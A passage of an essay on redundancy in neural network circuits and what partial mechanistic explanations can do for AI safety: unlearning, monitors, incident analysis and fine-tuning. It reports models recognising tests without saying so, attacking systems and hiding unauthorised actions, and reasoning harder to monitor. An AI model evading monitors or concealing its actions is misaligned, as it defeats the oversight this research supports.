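Polger and Shapiro's demand for relevant differences also still applies, but the test for relevance has to change. Boone counts a feature of a mechanism as relevant if changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the outcome. In an OR gate with both heads active, neither head passes this test, because the other is enough to produce the outcome. So the researcher also has to test each head with the other switched off.

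### The grain of description

Whether a function is degenerate depends on how finely we describe the function and the structures that perform it. Fan takes an example from Uta Noppeney and colleagues, in which several populations of neurons can each enable a person to read a word. There may be only one realizer if scientists describe the structure more coarsely, as one region of the cortex, or the function more finely, as reading by matching letters to sounds.

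Boone makes a similar point about hearts. Insect and vertebrate hearts have the same function if it is described as pumping a nutrient fluid, but different functions if it is described as moving oxygen-carrying blood through closed vessels. Fish and human hearts both fit the second description, but they differ once it specifies whether the heart also sends blood separately to the lungs.

In GPT-2, EdgePruning's circuits overlapped much more when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary than when they only had to choose the right name. Some of the apparent degeneracy therefore came from describing the behaviour only as "prefers Mary to John". But a more precise description can still leave many realizers, since 452,516 circuits passed the stricter lobster test.

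A coarser description of the structure can also make degeneracy disappear. If a researcher merges heads A and B into one variable, as causal abstraction allows, that variable is the only realizer. The merged description is adequate for predicting the network's answers on ordinary prompts, but too coarse for predicting what happens when someone removes A.

Fan notes that scientists can always avoid degeneracy by splitting a function into finer ones, but that they sometimes have good reasons not to, such as wanting to explain what all the variants have in common. The choice isn't arbitrary, though. Two neurons would not be degenerate just because they differed in colour. And if Ross is right, once researchers have specified exactly which outcome they want to explain, the facts determine which causes explain it.

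## Does faithfulness require a single causal story?

Even when researchers agree on which behaviour of a network to explain, they keep finding different explanations of it, and many of these pass the same tests. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. A faithful explanation reports the causal structure that produced the behaviour.
2. Exactly one causal structure produced it.
3. Rival explanations pass every test of faithfulness.
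4. So either the tests are too weak or the second premise is false.

The conclusion follows only if the rival explanations contradict each other. If they describe different parts of the same structure, both can be faithful without any fault in the tests or the second premise.

### What did produce the answer, and what could have

The usual circuit score measures what a circuit can do alone, but the first premise concerns what produced the behaviour in the intact network. If head B copies "Mary" only when head A fails, the circuit {B} scores perfectly even though B did nothing in the intact network.

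In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the network's. For explanatory faithfulness, it must also predict values close to the network's activations at every layer, for inputs from a stated distribution. The circuit {B} fails this second test because B is active in the circuit on prompts where it is silent in the intact network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an earlier account of how a small network does modular arithmetic as one that could meet their standard, and say that some other explanations do less well layer by layer.

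Taken literally, the first premise requires only matching activations, which is still not enough. If A and B are always active together, an explanation that treats them as an OR gate predicts the same activations on ordinary prompts as one that treats them as an AND gate, and only an intervention on one head can distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to want more than matching activations too, since they later require the explanation's causal structure to match the network's at each stage. With that addition, the first premise is a reasonable account of faithfulness.

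### One computation, many summaries

For any input, the network performs one full computation, and researchers can record every step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. They also say it is usually a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers can write this record in different units, as with Asiaee's rescaled neurons, but every version implies the same result for any intervention. So the second premise is true of the full computation.

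A computation can have many short summaries, because there are many ways to leave things out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless suppose that a network's behaviour on a given set of inputs has one ideal explanation, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned. They call this the ur-explanation, and they consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

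Their case rests on the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their representations did not correspond to structure in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations layer after layer, including under interventions, it would be a miracle if that explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

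Both steps support the claim that a successful explanation is roughly true, but neither supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. They also say that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to use it for. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a safety guarantee needs a precise one. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Similarly, 3.1 and 3.14 are both correct values of pi at different levels of precision. A computation can have many correct summaries, and the no-miracles argument gives no reason to single out one of them.

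### When two circuits contradict each other

Whether two summaries conflict depends on what researchers claim for them. "Head A is enough" and "head B is enough" are both true of a network in which either head can supply the name. But "head A is the mechanism" implies that the network would lose the answer without A, which is false here. Yavuz similarly argues that an intervention on a group of neurons that changes an answer is an "existence proof" that one such intervention works, and does not describe the necessary mechanism. The two IOI circuits with only 4 per cent of their connections in common contradict each other only if someone presents each as the only circuit.

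Some explanations that look like rivals are restatements of each other. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They add that equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one gives absurd results. By this criterion, the accounts based on A and on B are different, since a network could have one head and lack the other. They are still compatible, because a network with both heads fits both accounts. They conflict only if they predict different results for some experiment on this particular network.

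*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, opens with a real conflict between two explanations. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. each explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task, and both explanations seemed valid. Wu et al. then observed that the proposed mechanisms are inconsistent. At most one can be right as stated, so if both passed the available tests, those tests were too weak.

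### Which fact needs explaining?

Many rivalries between explanations disappear once researchers specify exactly which fact they want to explain (the explanandum). Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise specifying it precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture. If a model has two heads that can each copy a name, a researcher might want to explain one answer, the answers to all ordinary prompts, or what happens when heads are missing. The table lists what a correct explanation has to mention in each case.

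| How the heads share the work | One run | All ordinary prompts | Runs with heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is silent unless A fails | A | A | A, with B in reserve |
| A handles some prompts and B the rest | The active head | A and B | A and B |
| Both copy the name on every prompt | A or B (a tie) | A or B (a tie) | Both, and that either is enough |

In the first row, B is not part of the explanation of an ordinary run. In the second, neither head alone can explain all the prompts. In the third, the explanations are equally good until we ask what happens when components are removed.

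B is excluded in the first row because of an extra question about what B was doing during the run. Narrowing the explanandum to that run would not exclude B by itself, since the circuit {B} reproduces that run's output as well as it reproduces all the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the general rule: if at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

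The paper treats explanations as statistical estimates. An explanation is a simpler model that researchers fit to the network, and they must choose which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure error. If exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than picking one arbitrarily.

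We can calculate the effect of adding questions in its OR-gate example. Heads A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a candidate circuit sets any head it leaves out to 0. One set of questions contains only the question of what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. A second set adds four questions about what it outputs when we force A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1. All five questions have equal weight. The circuits then give the following shares of wrong answers.

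| Circuit | Ordinary inputs only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} can fail to match the network under two interventions. When we force A to 0, the circuit always outputs 0, but the network can still output 1 through B. When we force B to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit's output doesn't change because the circuit doesn't include B.

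Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention. Swapping heads A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two heads alike must give {A} and {B} the same score and can't choose between them.

The tie also applies only when X is 1, where either head alone guarantees an output of 1. When X is 0, the output is 0 only because both heads are 0. The circuit {A} gets this case right because the ablation sets B to 0, a fact that the explanation leaves out. An output of 1 therefore has two sufficient explanations, while an output of 0 has one, which includes both heads.

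More interventions won't settle every disagreement between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes overdetermination, which calls for asking more questions, from underspecification, where too many kinds of explanation fit and we need to allow fewer of them. Two sparse autoencoders that describe the same plane with different directions are closer to underspecification, since further interventions may never distinguish them.

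### Explaining the redundancy itself

A researcher can also explain the two-head network with a single causal story that covers both routes, by saying that at least one of the heads copies the name.

Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 neuroscience study by Li and colleagues of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. One side might maintain this activity by itself, both might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. The results supported the idea that either side can maintain the activity and, through the connection between them, restore it in the other. An explanation that mentioned only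 one side could not have predicted both results.

When there are more parts, an explanation that describes the redundancy is useful only if it is short. "Any 4 of these 12 parts are enough" replaces a list of 495 subsets. Recording whether each subset is enough would take 495 bits, while recording how many parts are needed, a number from 1 to 12, takes four bits.

Changing one part at a time from all-on or all-off can't establish the rule "any 4 of 12". Removing one part when all 12 are active leaves 11, and switching one on when none is active gives 1. Every rule from "any 2 of 12" to "any 11 of 12" predicts the same results for these experiments. Removing the parts one after another would show how many are needed in at most 12 steps, but only if the parts are interchangeable. To verify that, a researcher would have to show that all 495 groups of four work and all 220 groups of three fail.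 Even then, the researcher would be assuming that adding a part never stops a working group from working.

The neurons in Yavuz's experiments were not interchangeable. In each of the ten Qwen cases where the answer flipped, the smallest subset that could flip it had at most six of the twelve neurons. If every subset of that size had worked, there would have been two working subsets with no neuron in common, because twelve neurons divide into two groups of six. Seven of the ten cases had no such pair, so no rule of the form "any *k* of these 12" can be true for those seven.

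A weighted sum does better. It adds up the separate effects of the neurons in a subset and multiplies the total by about 0.8, because the neurons' combined effect is usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In a typical case, these 13 numbers explained between 84 and 90 per cent of the variation across the 4,096 subsets, depending on the model. The rule will still misjudge some subsets that only just flip the answer or only just fail to.

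Weights don't always work either. Suppose A and B together are enough, and so are C and D, but A and C are not, and neither are B and D. The combined weight of A and B must reach some threshold, and so must that of C and D, so all four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But the combined weight of A and C must be below the threshold, and so must that of B and D, so the same four weights add up to less than twice the threshold. No set of weights can satisfy both conditions, so the short description has to name the two pairs.

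In the worst case, the groups of four that work have no short description. They could be any of the 2^495 possible selections from the 495 groups, and no notation can describe most of those selections in far fewer than 495 bits. The researcher then has to choose between an exact list and a shorter rule that is sometimes wrong.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest or the most general. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this preference into a list of explanatory virtues, properties they regard as signs of truth. The list includes accuracy, simplicity, unification (explaining several observations together) and fruitfulness (predicting data not used to form the explanation).

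They acknowledge that virtues can conflict, and redundancy makes this likely. One of their measures of simplicity counts the entities an explanation mentions, and by that measure a four-part circuit is simpler than "any 4 of these 12". Fruitfulness favours the longer account, because it also predicts what happens when the four parts are missing. A researcher who ranks simplicity first may therefore choose the four-part circuit, which fails as an explanation after the first ablation.

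Another virtue on the list comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score,

log(accuracy) − complexity,

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. In the two-head network, replacing A with B in the circuit {A} changes neither term. The score can't choose between the two circuits, but the free exchange is informative, because it shows that the data give no reason to name A in particular.

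They find compact proofs the most promising method. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy, and a better explanation gives a higher guarantee or a shorter computation. Running the network on every input gives the tightest guarantee but takes the most computation. Compact proofs are particularly useful for redundant networks because they apply to the intact network, so they can't assume the other head is set to 0. In the example above, a proof that the output is 0 when X is 0 has to account for both heads. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

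### What would make an explanation wrong?

Pluralists doubt that there is one correct explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition into parts. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder may divide a model's activity into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how researchers set it up. Researchers often see this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues argue that it is a problem only if there is a single correct list of features. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts.

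This is persuasive when one description fills in the details of another. It doesn't help with the circuits {A} and {B}, which are at the same level and omit different things. Usefulness is also too weak a standard if it means only that an explanation helps someone change the output. The twelve neurons in Yavuz's capital-city task could be used to change the answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the capital.

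The statistical view gives pluralists a stricter standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that no explanation is correct for every purpose. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, the facts determine which candidate does best. An explanation is wrong if it gives wrong answers to the questions it was meant to answer. The paper adds that realists, who believe a network implements one particular algorithm, also need identifiable tasks, because their evidence has to single out that algorithm. A realist could reply that the algorithm exists whether or not anyone can identify it, but even if that is true, it gives no reason to believe that a particular published circuit describes the algorithm.

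A weakness of this standard is that researchers choose the questions and could pick ones that suit a favourite explanation. The paper acknowledges this and asks only that they report their choice. Reporting it gives little protection if they then claim more than the questions tested, for example by testing a circuit only in isolation and then calling it the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between measurement and claim as a separate type of failure.

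A fully specified intervention on a network has only one result, so two explanations that predict different results for it can't both be right, whatever purpose each serves.

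## Which explanations still serve alignment

An argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, draws a discouraging conclusion from redundancy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Mechanistic interpretability tries to predict and control an AI system by breaking it into causal components and rebuilding an account of its behaviour from them.
2. A network can represent the same concept with many different patterns of activation.
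3. It can also produce the same behaviour through different pathways, as self-repair demonstrates.
4. The network's computations are therefore multiply realizable.
5. So mechanistic explanation has limited use in safety work, and better tools won't fully overcome the limits.

The premises are mostly sound. Researchers can change a network's activations considerably without changing its behaviour, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tested.

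The last step is much weaker. Multiple realizability counts against an explanation that presents one realizer as necessary, but not against one that lists the realizers or names what they have in common. Locks are still useful on a house with three doors, but someone has to lock all three. The dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues also showed that self-repair can itself be explained mechanistically.

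The argument also has to assume either that there are too many realizers to find or that some process is selecting for the ones the explanation leaves out. This assumption sometimes holds. For example, if developers train a model to avoid a warning sign in its activations, training may favour a version that behaves the same way without showing the sign. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for.

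Take a harmful output that occurs whenever route A or route B is active, and a researcher who has found only A.

| Aim | What the researcher needs to know | Is A enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the output can't occur | That both routes stay inactive on every input | No |
| Remove the capability | A set of parts whose removal stops both routes | No |
| Detect the harmful process | A sign that appears when a route is active | Yes if the sign appears, no if it doesn't |
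| Say why one output occurred | Which routes were active in that run | Only if B was inactive |
| Predict behaviour after more training | Which routes training will keep, weaken or create | No |

### Showing that a behaviour can't occur

One advantage of ordinary testing is that it counts failures by any route, including routes nobody has found. But it gives little information about rare failures. If a model behaves well on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from those it will receive, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000, but it could easily still fail on one in a million.

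*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an alternative that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hopes to develop. ARC wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would behave catastrophically, even if it had never done so in testing. Researchers would record the structure that training adds to the weights, use it to improve the estimate, and then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. They would never assume that the model, or any part of it, behaves in unseen cases as it does in observed ones.

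Parts that are harmless alone can still do harm together. Winer points out that checking one neuron at a time would fail, because deception lies in how components interact. He wants to divide the problem into pieces that are simple and can't "conspire", which in practice means they are statistically independent.

If a model has two safeguards that each fail on one prompt in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one prompt in a million. If they fail on the same prompts, both fail together on one in 1,000. Someone who studied each safeguard separately would get the same results in both cases, although the risk of both failing differs by a factor of a thousand.

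ARC is still far from applying this to a language model. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron over random inputs with less compute than sampling. But its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, which lack the structure of a trained network. ARC also needs a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants. Even then, the result would be a low estimated probability of unwanted behaviour, which is weaker than a proof that such behaviour can't occur. Compact proofs would give that guarantee, but nobody has made them work at the scale of a language model.

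### Removing a capability

To remove a capability, researchers need a cut set, and they usually also want to leave other capabilities intact. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), the team that sorted connections into AND gates, OR gates and ADDERs, turn this into a logic problem. They find one circuit for the capability to remove and another for a capability to keep, and write both as logical formulas. A solver then looks for a way to make the first circuit's output false and the second's true.

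For example, suppose that the hazardous capability needs either A or B, while a useful one needs both B and C. The solver must switch off A and B to stop the hazardous capability, but leave B and C on to keep the useful one, so the two aims conflict over B. The method first retrains components like A to forget, then retrains components like B with a loss that balances both aims. It treats ADDERs cautiously, requiring the solver to switch off every contributor to the hazardous capability and leave on every contributor to the useful one.

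Chen and colleagues report that their method makes a model forget more of what it is meant to forget, and keep more of the rest, than earlier ways of choosing what to retrain. But the method depends on the circuit, so if the search missed a route, the solver's cut set will miss it too.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, suggests that choosing components by circuit may help less than it seems. It compared retraining a circuit's components with retraining an equal number of random ones. The retraining was meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge in one experiment and induction, the skill of continuing repeated patterns, in the other. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the target task (higher means more forgetting) and accuracy on unrelated science questions.

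| Components retrained | Biology: wrong answers | Science accuracy | Induction: wrong answers | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random selection | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit beat the random selection by only 2 percentage points of forgetting on biology and 0.3 on induction. The gap would probably be much larger if the circuit contained a cut set that the random selection lacked. Most of the extra forgetting seems to have come from retraining fewer components, regardless of which ones.

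Wrong answers are also weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. The biology test offers four options per question, so a model that guesses gets 75 per cent wrong, and a model that knows the answers but has learned not to give them could score the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other teams had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods hide the knowledge. Where the forgetting generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, in which a trigger in the input switches on a particular behaviour.

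*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a forum post, offers an explanation for why a small amount of further training can bring back an unlearned capability. Training spreads a capability across the weights in whatever way is useful for prediction, and most unlearning methods change the weights very little. They suppress the behaviour but leave the mechanism that produces it in place.

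Researchers can study this more directly in a network whose contents they know. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses a small network in which each concept is represented by a particular combination of inputs. "Positive" neurons detect these combinations, and "negative" neurons cancel false alarms. One could suppress a concept by deleting its positive neurons or by strengthening negative ones. The output would be the same, but strengthening the negative neurons would leave the concept in place, so anyone could recover it by weakening them.

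A cut set for the intact model is not enough to remove a capability if users can retrain the model. A better test would be to retrain the model briefly on related data and compare how quickly the capability returns with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. If the capability returns much faster, the removal was incomplete.

### Detecting a harmful process

A monitor can be useful without covering every route. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's runs involve a harmful process, which uses route A in 60 per cent of those runs and route B in the rest. The monitor detects only A, and it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless runs. An alarm raises the probability of the harmful process from 1 per cent to 38 per cent, which is worth investigating, while the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 0.4 per cent. If training later shifts the process entirely to B, the absence of an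 alarm will no longer lower the probability.

Redundancy can also help a monitor. If both routes write along the same direction in the residual stream, a monitor can read that direction without identifying which route was active.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary words without identifying any circuit. The tool consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Other methods supported these findings.

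The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful or even readable. A description could contain a false statement that helps the reconstruction. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. Even if a description of an activation's contents is correct, the model may not use all of them. The tool is therefore good for finding leads, which investigators then have to check with interventions.

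Individual neurons can detect harmful text too. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some signs of a model's training appear in its activations even when the model is not showing the behaviour of interest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference in activations reveals the subject even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding that difference back to the activations makes the model produce text resembling the fine-tuning data. An auditor can therefore learn what a model was fine-tuned on without knowing which components learned it.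 The trace might be much fainter if the model was trained on a broad mixture of data.

### Saying why one output occurred

After an incident, investigators want to know what caused the action the model took. This often means finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context led to the decision. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this need is growing because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

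To explain a single action, investigators can ignore a backup that stayed inactive, but not a component that made the action less likely. When they test a component, they also have to hold the others at the values they had in that run. Otherwise, self-repair can make the components that contributed most look unimportant, as it did with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

Context can be redundant as well. If two documents in a prompt each suggest the same harmful action, deleting just one may not change what the model does. An investigator who tests them one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither document influenced the model.

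An incident report is often also meant to prevent a repetition, and for that purpose the inactive backup pathways matter again. If developers disable only the pathway that was active, the model may do the same thing next time through a backup. The causes of one output also don't establish how the system works in general, which is what the legal filing that Mahale tested is supposed to describe.

### Predicting behaviour after further training

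Developers often continue training a model after researchers have studied it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues tracked circuits while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. To measure how much a circuit had changed, they compared the effect of intervening on each connection before and after training:

circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect before − effect after|

Rescaling the result made it possible to compare tasks. Circuits changed substantially even on tasks that the models had already mastered. Attention components changed more than MLP components. With all parameters free to change, the distances were 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLP components when the model was unlearning biology, and 1.25 and 0.89 when it was unlearning induction.

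This is a problem for a popular way of fine-tuning, in which developers locate the components responsible for a task and freeze everything else. The frozen part may include components that the model would have come to use for the task. On arithmetic, retraining 800 components from the original circuit worked better than retraining the whole model, but not substantially better than retraining 800 random ones. Retraining the components of the circuit found *after* an unrestricted training run worked much better. This supports the explanation that the original circuit was out of date, though the method is impractical because it requires training the model first. Retraining the original circuit, random components or the whole model never raised arithmetic accuracy above its starting level, so the experiment is a better test of limiting damage than of guiding learning.

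Some of the measured change may come from redundancy rather than from the mechanism moving. If A and B feed an OR gate, removing A has no effect as long as B works. If fine-tuning weakens B, the effect of removing A rises from 0 to 1, and the circuit distance grows by 1 even though A's weights haven't changed.

Noise could also contribute. Chen and colleagues compared circuits extracted from different samples of the same task. In the unrestricted unlearning runs, the rank correlations were 0.78 and 0.75 for attention but 0.96 and 0.88 for MLPs, so the measurements were less repeatable for attention, where the distances were larger. Measuring the distance between circuits found by repeated searches on unchanged weights would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

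Other evidence suggests that some parts of an explanation last longer. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, which researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, with those of the original models. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A correct account of what a neuron does may therefore stay correct even if the list of neurons that matter for a task changes. These results concern different models and tasks from the circuit study, so they don't settle how long either kind of account lasts. Researchers should retest an explanation after every update, which is easier for a claim about one direction than for a list of 800 components.

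### What the laboratories are doing

Anthropic used to aim for something close to a full explanation. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was working well enough for the company to build monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

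The change is also a response to newer models. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A simple difference between activations was useful in that study, even though the researchers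 had nothing close to a complete explanation of the model.

Much of the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was a disagreement about whether gradual progress of this kind can be enough. One participant expected it to reduce the risks greatly without ever "solving" alignment, and thought a deeper change of approach might achieve more or waste a lot of time.

The new priorities suit redundant networks fairly well, because an incomplete explanation can still be valuable for monitoring and incident investigation. But neither can show that a dangerous capability is absent, and a team that forgets this may trust a monitor too much when it raises no alarms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding among the main risks of interpretability research.

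In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of Goodfire makes the most optimistic recent case for continuing to seek full explanations. He argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early, because poor tools and flaws in older network designs made neurons look harder to interpret than they are. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons seemed interpretable. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

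If he is right, superposition is less of an obstacle than many researchers believed, and they may have less need for sparse autoencoders, whose features are unstable. Redundancy would remain, though. The job of the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied is easy to describe, but the researchers had to test combinations of them to learn how many the model needs.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), questions what the Goodfire results mean for safety, including the finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. testingthewaters points out that interpretability was supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which prompts researchers use. Rare cases have very little effect on average loss. If a harmful behaviour appeared on one token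 in a million and depended entirely on weak activations, removing them could eliminate the behaviour without visibly changing the average, and an explanation that ignored them would miss it.

Full explanations are most valuable for ruling out a behaviour or removing it permanently, since both require covering every pathway that could produce it. The practical teams haven't found a substitute for full explanations in these uses and have mostly chosen to work on others.

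### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can train a network whose structure supports explanations, instead of trying to explain a finished one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Most of the model is a transformer. They inserted a layer between the transformer and the output that represents the text in terms of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable names. To train this layer, they labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

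The layer adds its contributions together, so the score of each possible output splits exactly:

logit = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed features + remainder

The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10 per cent of similar-sized models on benchmarks, though those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments with smaller models, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with model size, and larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

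In this last layer, anyone can calculate redundancy from the concepts' contributions. Suppose two concepts each add 4 to a word's lead over its nearest rival, and everything else subtracts 3, leaving a lead of 5. Removing one concept reduces the lead to 1, so the model would still choose the word. Removing both reduces it to −3, so the model would no longer choose it, which makes the pair a cut set. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher would have to search for this cut set, and later components could change their output in response to the removals.

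However, the arithmetic starts only after the transformer has finished its computation. Many different heads and neurons could still activate the same concept, and the list of concepts doesn't show which of them did. Suppressing a concept at the output also leaves the information in the transformer, where it could still influence the answer through related concepts, unnamed features or the remainder. And because the model writes text in stages, an edit at one stage changes the input to later ones, which may activate other concepts. Steerling-8B therefore provides much better evidence about which concepts favoured a word than about whether the model has lost a dangerous capability.

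Redundancy can also persist among readable parts, as it did in Oskin's specially built transformer. Developers who want fewer alternative routes would have to train for that directly, but in a model with no spare routes, the failure of a single part could disable a safeguard.
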